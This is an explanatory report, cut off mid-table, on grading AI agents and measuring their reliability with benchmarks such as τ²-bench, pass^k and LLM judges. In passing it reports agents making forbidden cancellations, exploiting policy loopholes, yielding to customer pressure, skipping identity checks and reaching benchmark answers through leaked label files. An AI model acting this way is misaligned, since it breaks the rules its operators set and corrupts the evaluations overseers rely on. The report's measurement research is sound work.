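# Measuring the reliability of AI agents without proprietary judges or large-scale human labelling

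## What a grader does and why agents are hard to grade

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that look up or change something such as a customer record, a file or a web page. Companies now deploy agents to write code, do research and answer customers. An agent's behaviour varies between runs, so one good result is weak evidence about the next. To measure an agent's reliability (how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it does its work), evaluators have to run it many times and judge whether each run went well. They usually have a strong proprietary model or paid people make that judgement. How far cheaper and more open methods can replace either depends on what the judgement involves, and for agents it involves much more than checking an answer against a key.

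### A cancelled booking

A customer asks an airline's support agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy does not allow the cancellation, so the agent should refuse. Instead it calls the `cancel_reservation` tool, the database records the cancellation, and the conversation ends politely. Im (2026) recorded this episode while comparing ways of scoring agents in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*.

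The episode was simulated and comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a common way of scoring them. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes three simulated service desks. The airline desk has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets six tools that only read the database and six that write to it. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer from written instructions.

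A *task* is the test case: the starting database, the customer's instructions, the policy, and whatever the designers have stored about the right result. An *episode* is an agent's complete attempt at one task, and its *trace* is the full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and changes to data. A *grader* is the program, model or person that judges the episode. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the cancellation episode, even checking the database for the cancellation would not be enough, because the cancellation went through when it should not have.

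### The oracle problem

Running the agent is cheaper than grading it. Im's model calls cost less than five cents an episode, including some automatic judging. But to know whether the cancellation was right, somebody has to read the policy, look up the type of booking, and compare the two.

Software testers faced this problem long before language models. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. The oracle problem is the difficulty of making that distinction for a given input. Researchers had by then spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but Barr and colleagues point out that none of those advances addressed how to check the outputs. A function that squares its input can be checked with one line of arithmetic, but most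 industrial software has no formal specification, and a person checks its behaviour by hand.

Barr and colleagues also state exactly what one would want from an oracle. Let *G* be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and let *D* be the oracle that the tester really has. For any run *a*:

- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*): whatever *D* accepts is in fact right.
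- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*): *D* accepts everything that is in fact right.

In general no oracle manages both, and *G* itself is out of reach in all but trivial cases.

People who grade agents usually talk about errors rather than soundness and completeness. A *false pass* is a bad episode that the grader accepts, which breaks soundness, and a *false fail* is a good episode that it rejects, which breaks completeness. Im gave the trace of the forbidden cancellation to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to read an episode and return a verdict, and the judge passed it. False passes like this are probably harder to notice than false fails, because developers tend to read the episodes that failed and not the ones that passed.

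### What agents add to the problem

A squaring function has one right output for each input, but an agent's task often has several acceptable routes, and its designers will not have thought of all of them. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gives an example from the same airline tasks. The policy prohibits changes to basic economy bookings, and the grader required the agent to refuse such requests. But the policy also lets passengers change cabin class and allows flight changes in other cabins, so the model upgraded the customer first and then moved the flight. In other episodes it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". The grader marked these episodes as failures.

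Anthropic's own documents differ on whether it was wrong to fail them. The engineering guide calls the loophole a better solution for the user, while the system card describes it as a route to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent. A grader cannot settle this from the wording of the rule, because the dispute is over whether the wording or the intent should count.

Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline tasks, which dealt with the loopholes and several other faults in set-up and grading. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original tasks and 87.8% on the corrected ones, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% and 77.4%. The faults had lowered the two models' scores by different amounts, hiding a gap of about ten points between them.

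Agents also change the systems they work in, and an agent can make a wrong change while doing what the customer asked. For example, an agent might book the requested flight but also cancel a different reservation. A grader that checks only for the new flight will accept the episode. To catch the cancellation, the grader must compare the whole final database with the expected one, which someone has to have worked out in full.

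Part of an agent's result is also prose. Barres and colleagues let a task specify conditions in ordinary language, for example that the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue. An agent can satisfy that condition in many different wordings, and code that searches for a fixed phrase will miss most of them.

Compliance with rules that forbid an action is also hard to check from the final database. In the cancellation task, the correct final database is identical to the starting one, so an agent that broke down at the first message would also leave the correct database. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a definition of failure for AI systems has to cover unacceptable processes, including policy violations and unauthorised actions, as well as wrong outcomes. The paper would also count a system as successful when it recognises that its reasoning lacks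 support and abstains or hands over to a person.

Some forbidden steps do not change the final state. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 episodes in which the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect τ²-bench score, and found at least one breach of a procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). That figure probably overstates the harm. One common breach was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the protocol prohibits but need not affect anyone. Skipping a required confirmation before a cancellation would be more serious, but a grader that reads only the final database cannot tell the two apart.

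This is in some tension with the advice in Anthropic's guide to grade what the agent produced and not the path it took, because checks for a fixed sequence of tool calls fail valid alternatives. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a check that the agent never took a certain step still allows every other route.

### Three kinds of grader and the information they have

Programs, LLM judges and people can all grade an episode. The differences between them come largely from which of three pieces of information each has: the gold answer (the task's stored correct result), the text of the policy, and the trace.

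| Grader | Gold answer | Policy text | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that compares results with a key | Yes | No | Only the final data and the list of actions |
| LLM judge | Usually no | Only if the prompt includes it | Yes |
| Person | Usually no | Yes | Yes |

The cancellation episode is easy for the program to grade. The gold answer contains no action that writes to the database, but the final database has a cancelled booking, so the two do not match and the episode fails. The program does not contain the airline's rules and does not need them, because whoever wrote the gold answer had already applied them. An LLM judge without the policy is given only a civil conversation, a request and a successful tool call, none of which shows that the cancellation was forbidden. A person with the policy and the trace can reach the right verdict, but must work it out again for each episode and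 may get it wrong.

Anthropic's guide describes the practical trade-offs similarly. Code-based graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model-based graders can handle open-ended answers, but their verdicts vary and need calibration against human ones. Human graders set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

A benchmark can have gold answers because its designers control the task's world. They write the customer's request, fill the database and fix the date (in τ²-bench's simulated airline, it is always 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024). They can therefore work out the right final state once and reuse it for every later episode. Barres and colleagues automated this step for telephone support. One function creates a fault, for example by switching on a phone's airplane mode, another applies the known remedy, and a third checks that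 the service works again.

A deployed service has none of these advantages. Its customers can ask for anything, its records keep changing, and working out the correct result of each request in advance would mean doing the agent's job. Im notes that such services usually have no complete gold outcome, and Anthropic lists the lack of ground truth for grading among the drawbacks of monitoring agents in production.

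Gold answers are human judgements too, and some are wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) audited the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and found mismatched names and dates, as well as several answer keys that require a cancellation even though the customer has no qualifying reason. On those tasks, a program that compares results with the key will always fail an agent that correctly refuses and pass one that behaves like the agent in the running example. The Princeton researchers who maintain a public leaderboard for agents state on its *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks that 24 of the 50 have known faults in grading or specification.

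### Repeatability, validity and agreement

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy will give the same number ten times in a row. It is *repeatable*, and it is still wrong. Whether a measurement tracks what people take it to measure is a separate property, *validity*. (Measurement theorists call the first property "reliability", which invites confusion when the thing under measurement is the reliability of an agent.)

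Programs are the most repeatable graders, since the same input always produces the same verdict. Anthropic's guide describes a grader for the benchmark CORE-Bench that penalised the answer "96.12" because the stored value was "96.124991…", and it would have done so on every run. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on that benchmark. It scored 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and put the model in less restrictive surrounding software, so an unknown part of the increase came from fixing the grader. Running a faulty check again, or asking a judge the same question twice, does not expose this kind of error.

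The bathroom scale is at least easy to correct: subtract two kilos. Graders are worse off, because their errors depend on the episode and go in both directions. If false passes and false fails are each expressed as a share of all episodes, then

measured pass rate = true pass rate + false passes − false fails.

Suppose an agent handles 70 of 100 episodes correctly, and a grader accepts 12 of the 30 bad episodes and rejects 12 of the 70 good ones. The measured pass rate is 70%, which is correct, even though 24 of the verdicts are wrong. Anyone who used those verdicts to find the bad episodes would miss 40% of them. An accurate pass rate is therefore poor evidence that the individual verdicts are accurate, and the rates at which the grader accepts bad episodes and rejects good ones need to be measured separately.

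Measuring them takes a trusted reference, which is the thing in short supply. Evaluators therefore often fall back on asking whether two graders agree with each other. Raw agreement flatters graders when most episodes pass, since two graders who hand out passes freely will coincide much of the time whatever they are looking at. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₐ is the share of episodes on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes an episode. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

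Suppose two graders each pass 90% of episodes and agree on 85%. By chance, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of episodes and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. It is this low because the graders mostly disagree about which episodes are bad, which are the ones a grader is needed to find. Out of 200 episodes, each grader fails 20, but they both fail only 5 of the same episodes.

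Kappa can fall even when graders agree more often. In Im's study, two people judged whether the agent had complied with the policy in each of 120 episodes. They agreed on 65.0%, with a kappa of 0.317. After meeting to settle their criteria, they judged the episodes again, separately. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly, to 0.306. Both annotators answered "compliant" more often the second time, which raised chance agreement from about 49% to about 63% and cancelled the gain. A low kappa can therefore reflect lopsided verdicts as well as careless grading, and it is hard to interpret without each grader's pass rate.

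A high kappa doesn't prove validity either. Two LLM judges that both pass the forbidden cancellation still have a kappa of 1 if they reject the same few other episodes.

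## What reliability means and which measures need a correctness verdict

Suppose two airline support agents each handle 80% of requests correctly. One fails on all group bookings, which make up a fifth of requests. The other fails on one request in five at random, so it may refuse a refund today and grant the same refund tomorrow. The airline can work around the first agent's failures by sending group bookings to a person, but it can't predict which requests the second will get wrong. Both agents have the same average success, so telling them apart requires another measure.

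Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period and under stated operating conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that agents do not yet fit this definition, because nobody has settled whether reaching the right result by an unsafe route counts as a failure, the requests an agent may meet have no fixed distribution, and the software around it keeps changing. They therefore propose measures that evaluators can compute now and leave the formal definition for later. Pan and colleagues want a reliability claim to state from the outset which failures it covers, the conditions of use and the evidence, and they note that the evidence may no longer hold when the model, a prompt or a tool changes. This disagreement matters little on a benchmark, because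 the designers have already fixed the tasks, the environment and the test for failure. It matters more to anyone who wants to apply a benchmark score to a live service.

### Succeeding every time

The simplest measure of reliability is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a counterpart to pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Researchers use pass@k for code generation, where a programmer can produce ten versions of a function, run the unit tests and keep one that works. An airline can't choose the best of several attempts this way when its agent is talking to a customer.

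If an agent succeeds at a task with probability θ, and its attempts are independent, then

pass^k = θᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ.

With θ = 0.8 and *k* = 8, pass^8 is 0.17 and pass@8 is above 0.99999.

In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, the model GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Evaluators therefore have to compute pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the overall success rate to the *k*-th power usually gives a much lower number.

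Nobody knows θ, so evaluators run each task *n* times and count the *c* successes. The standard estimates are

- for pass^k: C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- for pass@k: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs. The eight runs form 28 pairs. In 15 of them both runs succeeded, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. In only one pair did both fail, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 0.96.

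*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that these estimates are unbiased. Any given set of *k* runs contains only successes with probability θᵏ, so the expected number of all-success sets is C(*n*, *k*)θᵏ, and dividing by C(*n*, *k*) gives θᵏ. The estimates are undefined when *n* is smaller than *k*, so an evaluator with five runs per task cannot report pass^8.

Raising the observed success rate to the *k*-th power, (*c*/*n*)ᵏ, overestimates pass^k on average, because it can in effect count the same run more than once. For a task with θ = 0.5 and five runs, the true pass^5 is 0.03, but this formula gives 0.11 on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of business workflows called Thinkingbox, still reports (*c*/*n*)ᵏ, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than *k* successes. Thinkingbox has 20 runs per task, so its bias at *k*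 = 5 is smaller than in this example. But the zeros are a weak reason to avoid the unbiased estimate when averaging over many tasks, because they help keep that average correct.

The choice between pass@k and pass^k can change the conclusion of an agent evaluation. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares the model Qwen-3.8-27b on Thinkingbox before and after reinforcement fine-tuning. The mean pass rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points across all five business scenarios. However, pass@k no longer differed significantly between the two versions at *k* = 5, and it was almost the same at *k* = 20. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks that it could already solve sometimes. A comparison based on pass@20 would have missed this improvement in reliability.

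Milletarì and Kundu also work out how far repeated runs can stand in for more tasks. With *M* tasks and *n* runs of each, the variance of the mean pass rate is

(τ² + E[θ(1 − θ)] / *n*) / *M*

where τ² is the variance of θ across tasks. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 outcomes as independent gave 0.025, about a third of the right value.

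### Twelve measures and what they require

A low pass^k has two possible causes. The agent may never solve the task, or it may solve it on some days and not on others. Rabanser and colleagues try to separate reliability from capability with twelve measures in four dimensions, which they drew from engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- *Consistency*: the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
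- *Robustness*: it performs about as well when conditions change.
- *Predictability*: its stated confidence matches its results.
- *Safety*: it seldom breaks rules, and when it does the harm is limited.

Their overall score is the average of the first three. They report safety separately, because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

For someone deciding who or what should do the grading, it is more useful to sort the measures by the information they require.

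| Information required | Measures |
|---|---|
| The log of actions and costs | Trajectory consistency (two versions), resource consistency |
| A pass or fail for each episode | Outcome consistency, three robustness ratios, calibration, discrimination, Brier score; also pass^k |
| A reading of the whole trace against a set of rules | Compliance, harm severity |

### Measures from logs alone

Both versions of trajectory consistency compare every pair of runs of the same task. The distributional version compares how often the agent used each type of action. It takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies, which is 0 when they are identical, and subtracts the average over all pairs from 1. The sequential version compares the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into the other. It divides this count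 by the length of the longer list and subtracts the average over all pairs from 1.

Suppose an agent looks up the customer, then the flight, then cancels. In a second run it looks up the flight before the customer. Each action occurs equally often in both runs, so distributional consistency is 1. Turning one list into the other requires substituting two of the three actions, so sequential consistency is 0.33.

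Resource consistency is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of a resource, such as cost or time, across runs divided by its mean, then averaged over all resources. If the standard deviation is half the mean for each resource, the agent scores 0.61.

A program can compute all these measures from the log, but in practice they sometimes depend on a correctness verdict too. Princeton University's *Methodology* page, which documents the team's code, limits the comparison of trajectories to successful runs because failures may vary for unrelated reasons. For resource consistency, an appendix to the paper applies the same restriction, but the *Methodology* page explicitly does not. Anyone who applies the restriction needs a grader, and the grader's errors change which runs are compared.

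Without the restriction, these measures describe how consistently an agent behaves, not how well it performs. An agent that cancels the wrong booking every time, using the same steps and at the same cost, would score 1 on all three.

### Measures that need a pass or fail

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the share of a task's runs that passed. A task scores 1 if its runs all passed or all failed, and 0 if exactly half passed. With five runs an exact half is impossible, and an agent that succeeds by coin flip scores 0.2 on average, not 0. In general the expected score for *K* runs is (2θ − 1)² + 4θ(1 − θ)/*K*, so scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable.

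The preprint used a different formula, which mistakenly gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. Scores computed that way are just the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results website, explains the correction.

High outcome consistency does not mean that an agent is any good. On the airline tasks, Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that model an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page gives 60.3% and 0.80. The newer model was right three times as often and hardly more consistent, because the older one failed so regularly. (The figures on both pages fit three runs per task rather than five, which would raise the coin-flip score to 0.33.)

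Each robustness measure is a ratio, capped at 1:

accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions.

The changed conditions are randomly failing tool calls, reformatted data and tool interfaces, and reworded instructions. Since each ratio compares an agent with itself, a weak agent can score well here too. Claude 3 Haiku's robustness on the airline tasks, for example, is 0.98.

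Predictability needs one more ingredient, a confidence rating. After each episode the agent receives its own record and rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is to have succeeded. *Calibration* sorts the episodes into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1. *Discrimination* is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. The *Brier score* covers both. In the version used here it is

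1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

where *c* is the confidence as a fraction and *y* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Take an agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence. Its calibration is perfect. Its discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance, since the rating gives no hint about which episodes went wrong. Its Brier score is 0.79.

The Brier score is less independent of capability than Rabanser and colleagues intend. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its accuracy. Agents on the airline tasks are mostly overconfident, and their Brier scores are close to their accuracy. Predictability makes up a third of the overall reliability score and is measured by the Brier score alone, so that third rises almost automatically when an agent gets more tasks right.

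### Measures that need the whole trace

Compliance is the share of episodes in which the agent broke no rule. Harm severity covers only the episodes with a violation. The worst violation in each gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the measure is 1 minus the average weight. The two combine into a safety score:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity).

For the airline tasks, the rules include checking the customer's identity, charging and refunding the right amounts, making no destructive change that the customer did not ask for, and not giving in to pressure. An agent can break these rules and still leave the final database correct, as happened in the τ²-bench episodes that scored perfectly despite procedural breaches. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that skips the identity check because the caller volunteers a booking reference. The caller is the account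 holder and the booking change is correct, but a stranger who guessed a reference could get past the agent in the same way.

They had GPT-4o read the traces, identify violations and rate their severity. They list this as a limitation because the judge has reliability problems of its own, and they name judge-free and human-validated safety measures as future work. Some rules depend more on a reader's judgment than others. A program with the right records could compare a refund with the price paid, but deciding whether the agent caved in to an emotional appeal is much harder to reduce to code.

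Agents with similar scores can differ in how often they fail this way. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* examined 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to be talked into violating the policy. An LLM judge found these cases as well.

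Three of the twelve measures need no correctness verdict if evaluators leave out the restriction to successful runs. Seven need a pass or fail, and two, compliance and harm severity, need a person or an LLM to read the run. On a benchmark with gold answers, a program can supply the pass or fail, so only those two measures depended on an LLM judge in this study. In a live service without gold answers, the seven pass-or-fail measures would also need a judge or a person, unless another test for correctness is available.

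### What 15 models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that call for web browsing, running code and reading files, and its grader compares a short final answer with a stored one. The other benchmark was τ-bench, from which they used 26 airline tasks after dropping 24 with known faults. They ran each task five times, with the models' randomness set to zero where the provider allowed it, although outputs can still vary at that setting.

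Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the team's announcement of the study's first version, reported similar results for 14 models over 18 months.

Some dimensions of reliability improved more than others. Most models scored near the maximum when tools failed or formats changed, but reworded instructions still caused problems for some. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where recent models are better at estimating their overall success rate but no better at identifying their own failures. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. The agents chose similar actions from run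 to run but varied the order. On safety, recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

By late November 2026 the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all released in April or May. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Later models may differ. The tracker also reports that in some earlier runs agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file that contained the correct label and through copies of the benchmark online. The team has closed these routes. Such leaks would distort measured reliability as well as accuracy, since an agent that looks up the answer every time is very consistent.

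The finding that reliability has improved only slightly depends partly on how the overall score is calculated. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness has little room to improve because every agent scores at least 0.84. Consistency ranges from 0.69 to 0.84, and most of the spread in the overall score comes from predictability, the dimension most closely tied to accuracy. The slow improvement in outcome consistency is therefore better evidence than the overall score that reliability lags behind accuracy. Small differences between models also mean little with only 26 airline tasks. If an agent gets 80% of them right, the standard error of that figure as an estimate of its accuracy on similar tasks can be as large as eight percentage points.

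### Whether reliability needs its own measures

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They accept that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence. But current agents are well short of that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones. When agents are sometimes wrong, two with the same accuracy can differ in reliability as much as the two airline agents at the start of this section.

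The objection gets gradually stronger as accuracy rises. An agent with an average success rate of *a* cannot have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%, so outcome consistency adds less and less to what accuracy already shows. Pass^k remains informative at higher accuracies. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has only a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure.

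Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming assistant that produces the same ideas every time is not very useful, and an agent that can take several routes to a goal may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or leave out dimensions that do not suit their purpose.

That reply works for trajectory consistency, but outcome consistency has a further problem. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to about 0, although its users are better off. It is safer to read outcome consistency next to accuracy, or to use pass^k, which never falls when an agent becomes more likely to succeed.

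### How grading errors distort the scores

If an agent does every task correctly every time but the grader wrongly fails 3% of its episodes, the measured pass^8 depends on how those errors are distributed across tasks. If each episode has an independent 3% chance of a false fail, the measured pass^8 is 0.97⁸, or about 0.78. If the grader instead fails every episode of 3% of the tasks because their answer keys are wrong, it is 0.97. The average pass rate is 97% in both cases. A grading program with some wrong answer keys produces the second pattern, while an LLM judge whose verdicts vary between episodes probably produces a mixture of the two.

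Grading errors that cancel out in the average pass rate do not cancel out in pass^k. The grader in the earlier example accepted 12 of 30 bad episodes and rejected 12 of 70 good ones, so the measured pass rate was still the correct 70%. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and never on the others, so that its true pass^8 is also 0.70. If the grader makes those errors independently, the measured pass^8 is 0.16, which makes a perfectly consistent agent look erratic.

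False passes can also hide fragility. Suppose rewording the instructions cuts an agent's accuracy from 80% to 40%, which gives a robustness of 0.5. If the grader accepts 40% of failed episodes, the measured accuracies will be 88% and 64%, and the measured robustness will be 0.73.

Outcome consistency is unusual because wrong answer keys may not affect it. The formula gives the same score to a task that always fails as to one that always passes, so the score doesn't change if a wrong key marks every pass on an always-passing task as a fail. Wrong keys do affect predictability, because an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will look overconfident if the key marks its answer wrong.

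The faulty τ-bench tasks bear this out. Princeton has published the scores of 13 agents on the *Benchmark* page for all 50 airline tasks and on the *Benchmark* page for the 26 clean ones. Averaged over the agents, they come to:

| Average over 13 agents | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Predictability | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |
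| Safety | 0.89 | 0.92 |

(Both pages use the old formula for outcome consistency, under which a reversed verdict makes no difference either.)

Of the four dimensions, predictability improved the most. Rabanser and colleagues again attribute this to the wrong answer keys, which had made justified confidence look like overconfidence. For example, the calibration of GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting is 0.68 on Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for all 50 tasks and 0.81 on the *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for the clean set. Part of the gain is also arithmetic, because an overconfident agent's Brier score rises with its accuracy. The small gain in safety needs another explanation, because the judge's instructions did not include the answer keys. Ambiguous or contradictory tasks may have led the agents to commit more violations.

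Faulty tasks affected pass^k much more than consistency. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes an audit in which LLM judges flagged tasks as possibly faulty and people checked them. The audit found 25 faulty tasks, including eight with ambiguous customer instructions and others with wrong keys or data. Removing them raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models' pass^5 on the faulty half therefore averaged under 2%, so the faults must have made nearly every model fail nearly every one of those tasks. The corrected figure may be somewhat too high, because the auditors began their search with tasks that almost no agent had solved and so were more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them.

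## Proprietary models as judges

Where a program with answer keys cannot grade an episode, evaluators usually turn to an LLM judge, and usually to a proprietary one.

### The argument for the judge

The case for doing so has three premises:

1. Many of an agent's results are open-ended, so no program can compare them with a stored answer.
2. People can grade them, but are too slow and expensive for thousands of episodes.
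3. Strong language models mostly agree with people.

If all three hold, a strong model can stand in for the people.

The second premise is the least controversial. Im spent $6.96 on 240 verdicts from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model and the most capable judge in that study, or about three cents each. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) paid annotators $50 an hour for *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their task, which is enough to buy about 1,700 of the judge's verdicts. The first premise is true of an agent's prose but less true of its changes to data.

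The third premise comes from research on chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) made the method popular for grading conversation, where there is rarely one right answer. According to *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), this line of work found that powerful judges such as GPT-4 can approach expert-level agreement on which answer is preferable. That is weak evidence of agreement on whether an airline's agent was allowed to cancel a booking, because the answer depends on a written rule and the fare class in a database rather than on preference.

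### A test on 2,160 episodes

Im tested the premise on two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which attempted 90 of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks 12 times each, under four arrangements of safeguards. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, graded every episode twice. It received the customer's instructions and the conversation with its tool calls, but not the policy or the gold answer. Im compared its verdicts with those of the benchmark's program, which has the gold answer.

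The judge gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the program on only 56.2%. The judge passed 96% of episodes and the program passed 53%. Two graders with those pass rates would agree on 53% of episodes by chance, so kappa is about 0.07. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the program rejected, and rejected only 17 that the program passed.

Since answer keys can be wrong, this comparison cannot show which grader erred. Two people therefore labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any grader's verdict or the gold answer. They answered three questions about each:

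- *Task correctness*: did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse an illegitimate one?
- *Policy compliance*: did it keep to the airline's or shop's policy?
- *Commitment correctness*: was it right to change the data, or to leave them alone?

They settled their disagreements in a meeting, and Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 episodes.

On task correctness, the judge agreed with the people on 58.4% of episodes, compared with 81.8% for the program and 56.8% for a grader that passed everything. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%, so an evaluator relying on it would have reported a pass rate of about 95% for agents that were right 57% of the time.

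The results on policy compliance are less informative. No grader did better than a rule that always answers "compliant", which scores 68.8%, but the two annotators also agreed least on this question.

The judge did worst on forbidden writes, meaning changes to data that the agent should not have made, such as the cancelled booking at the start of this report. It passed all 11 in the labelled sample, both with and without the policy in its prompt. The prompt had also cut long transcripts, which might have hidden the evidence, so Im repeated the test with the full text. The judge then passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it. Perhaps it mostly graded whether customers got what they wanted, since its prompt included the customer's instructions.

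Im cites other 2026 studies with similar findings. Advani studied 9,876 τ²-bench episodes and found that judges ranked a failed episode below a successful one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mohammadi found that when an agent's final answer was correct, judges detected only 45% of the defects in the steps that led to it.

### A check that uses two facts

Im compared the judge with a very simple program, the *boundary check*. It looks up whether the task calls for a change to the data and whether the agent made one. The first fact comes from the gold answer and the second from the tool log. Together they give four possible results:

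| | Agent changed data | Agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a change | Correct action | Missed action |
| Task calls for no change | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

The check passes correct actions and correct refusals and rejects the rest. It calls no model. The forbidden cancellation is a premature commitment.

On task correctness, the boundary check agreed with the people on 76.6% of episodes, 18 percentage points more than the judge did. It also caught all 11 forbidden writes, but it could not have missed any because of how they were defined. Im counted an episode as a forbidden write if the people judged the decision wrong and the agent had changed data in a task that called for no change. The second condition is also how the check defines a premature commitment, so it flags every forbidden write.

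A fairer test uses all 53 episodes in which the people judged the agent's decision to change or not change data to be wrong. The boundary check caught 24 of them, the benchmark's program 40 and the judge 8. In 25 of the 29 episodes that the boundary check missed, the agent was supposed to change something and did, but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. The check does not detect errors of this kind, such as booking the wrong flight.

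### Stronger judges, with and without the policy

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, so Im had two stronger models grade the 120 labelled episodes from full transcripts. The table gives their results on task correctness. The kappas and pass rates are calculated from Im's weighted error rates. The true pass rate, based on the human labels, is 57%.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Kappa | Pass rate it would report | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes rejected (of 55) |
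|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 0.10 | 94% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 0.12 | 95% | 11 | 0 |
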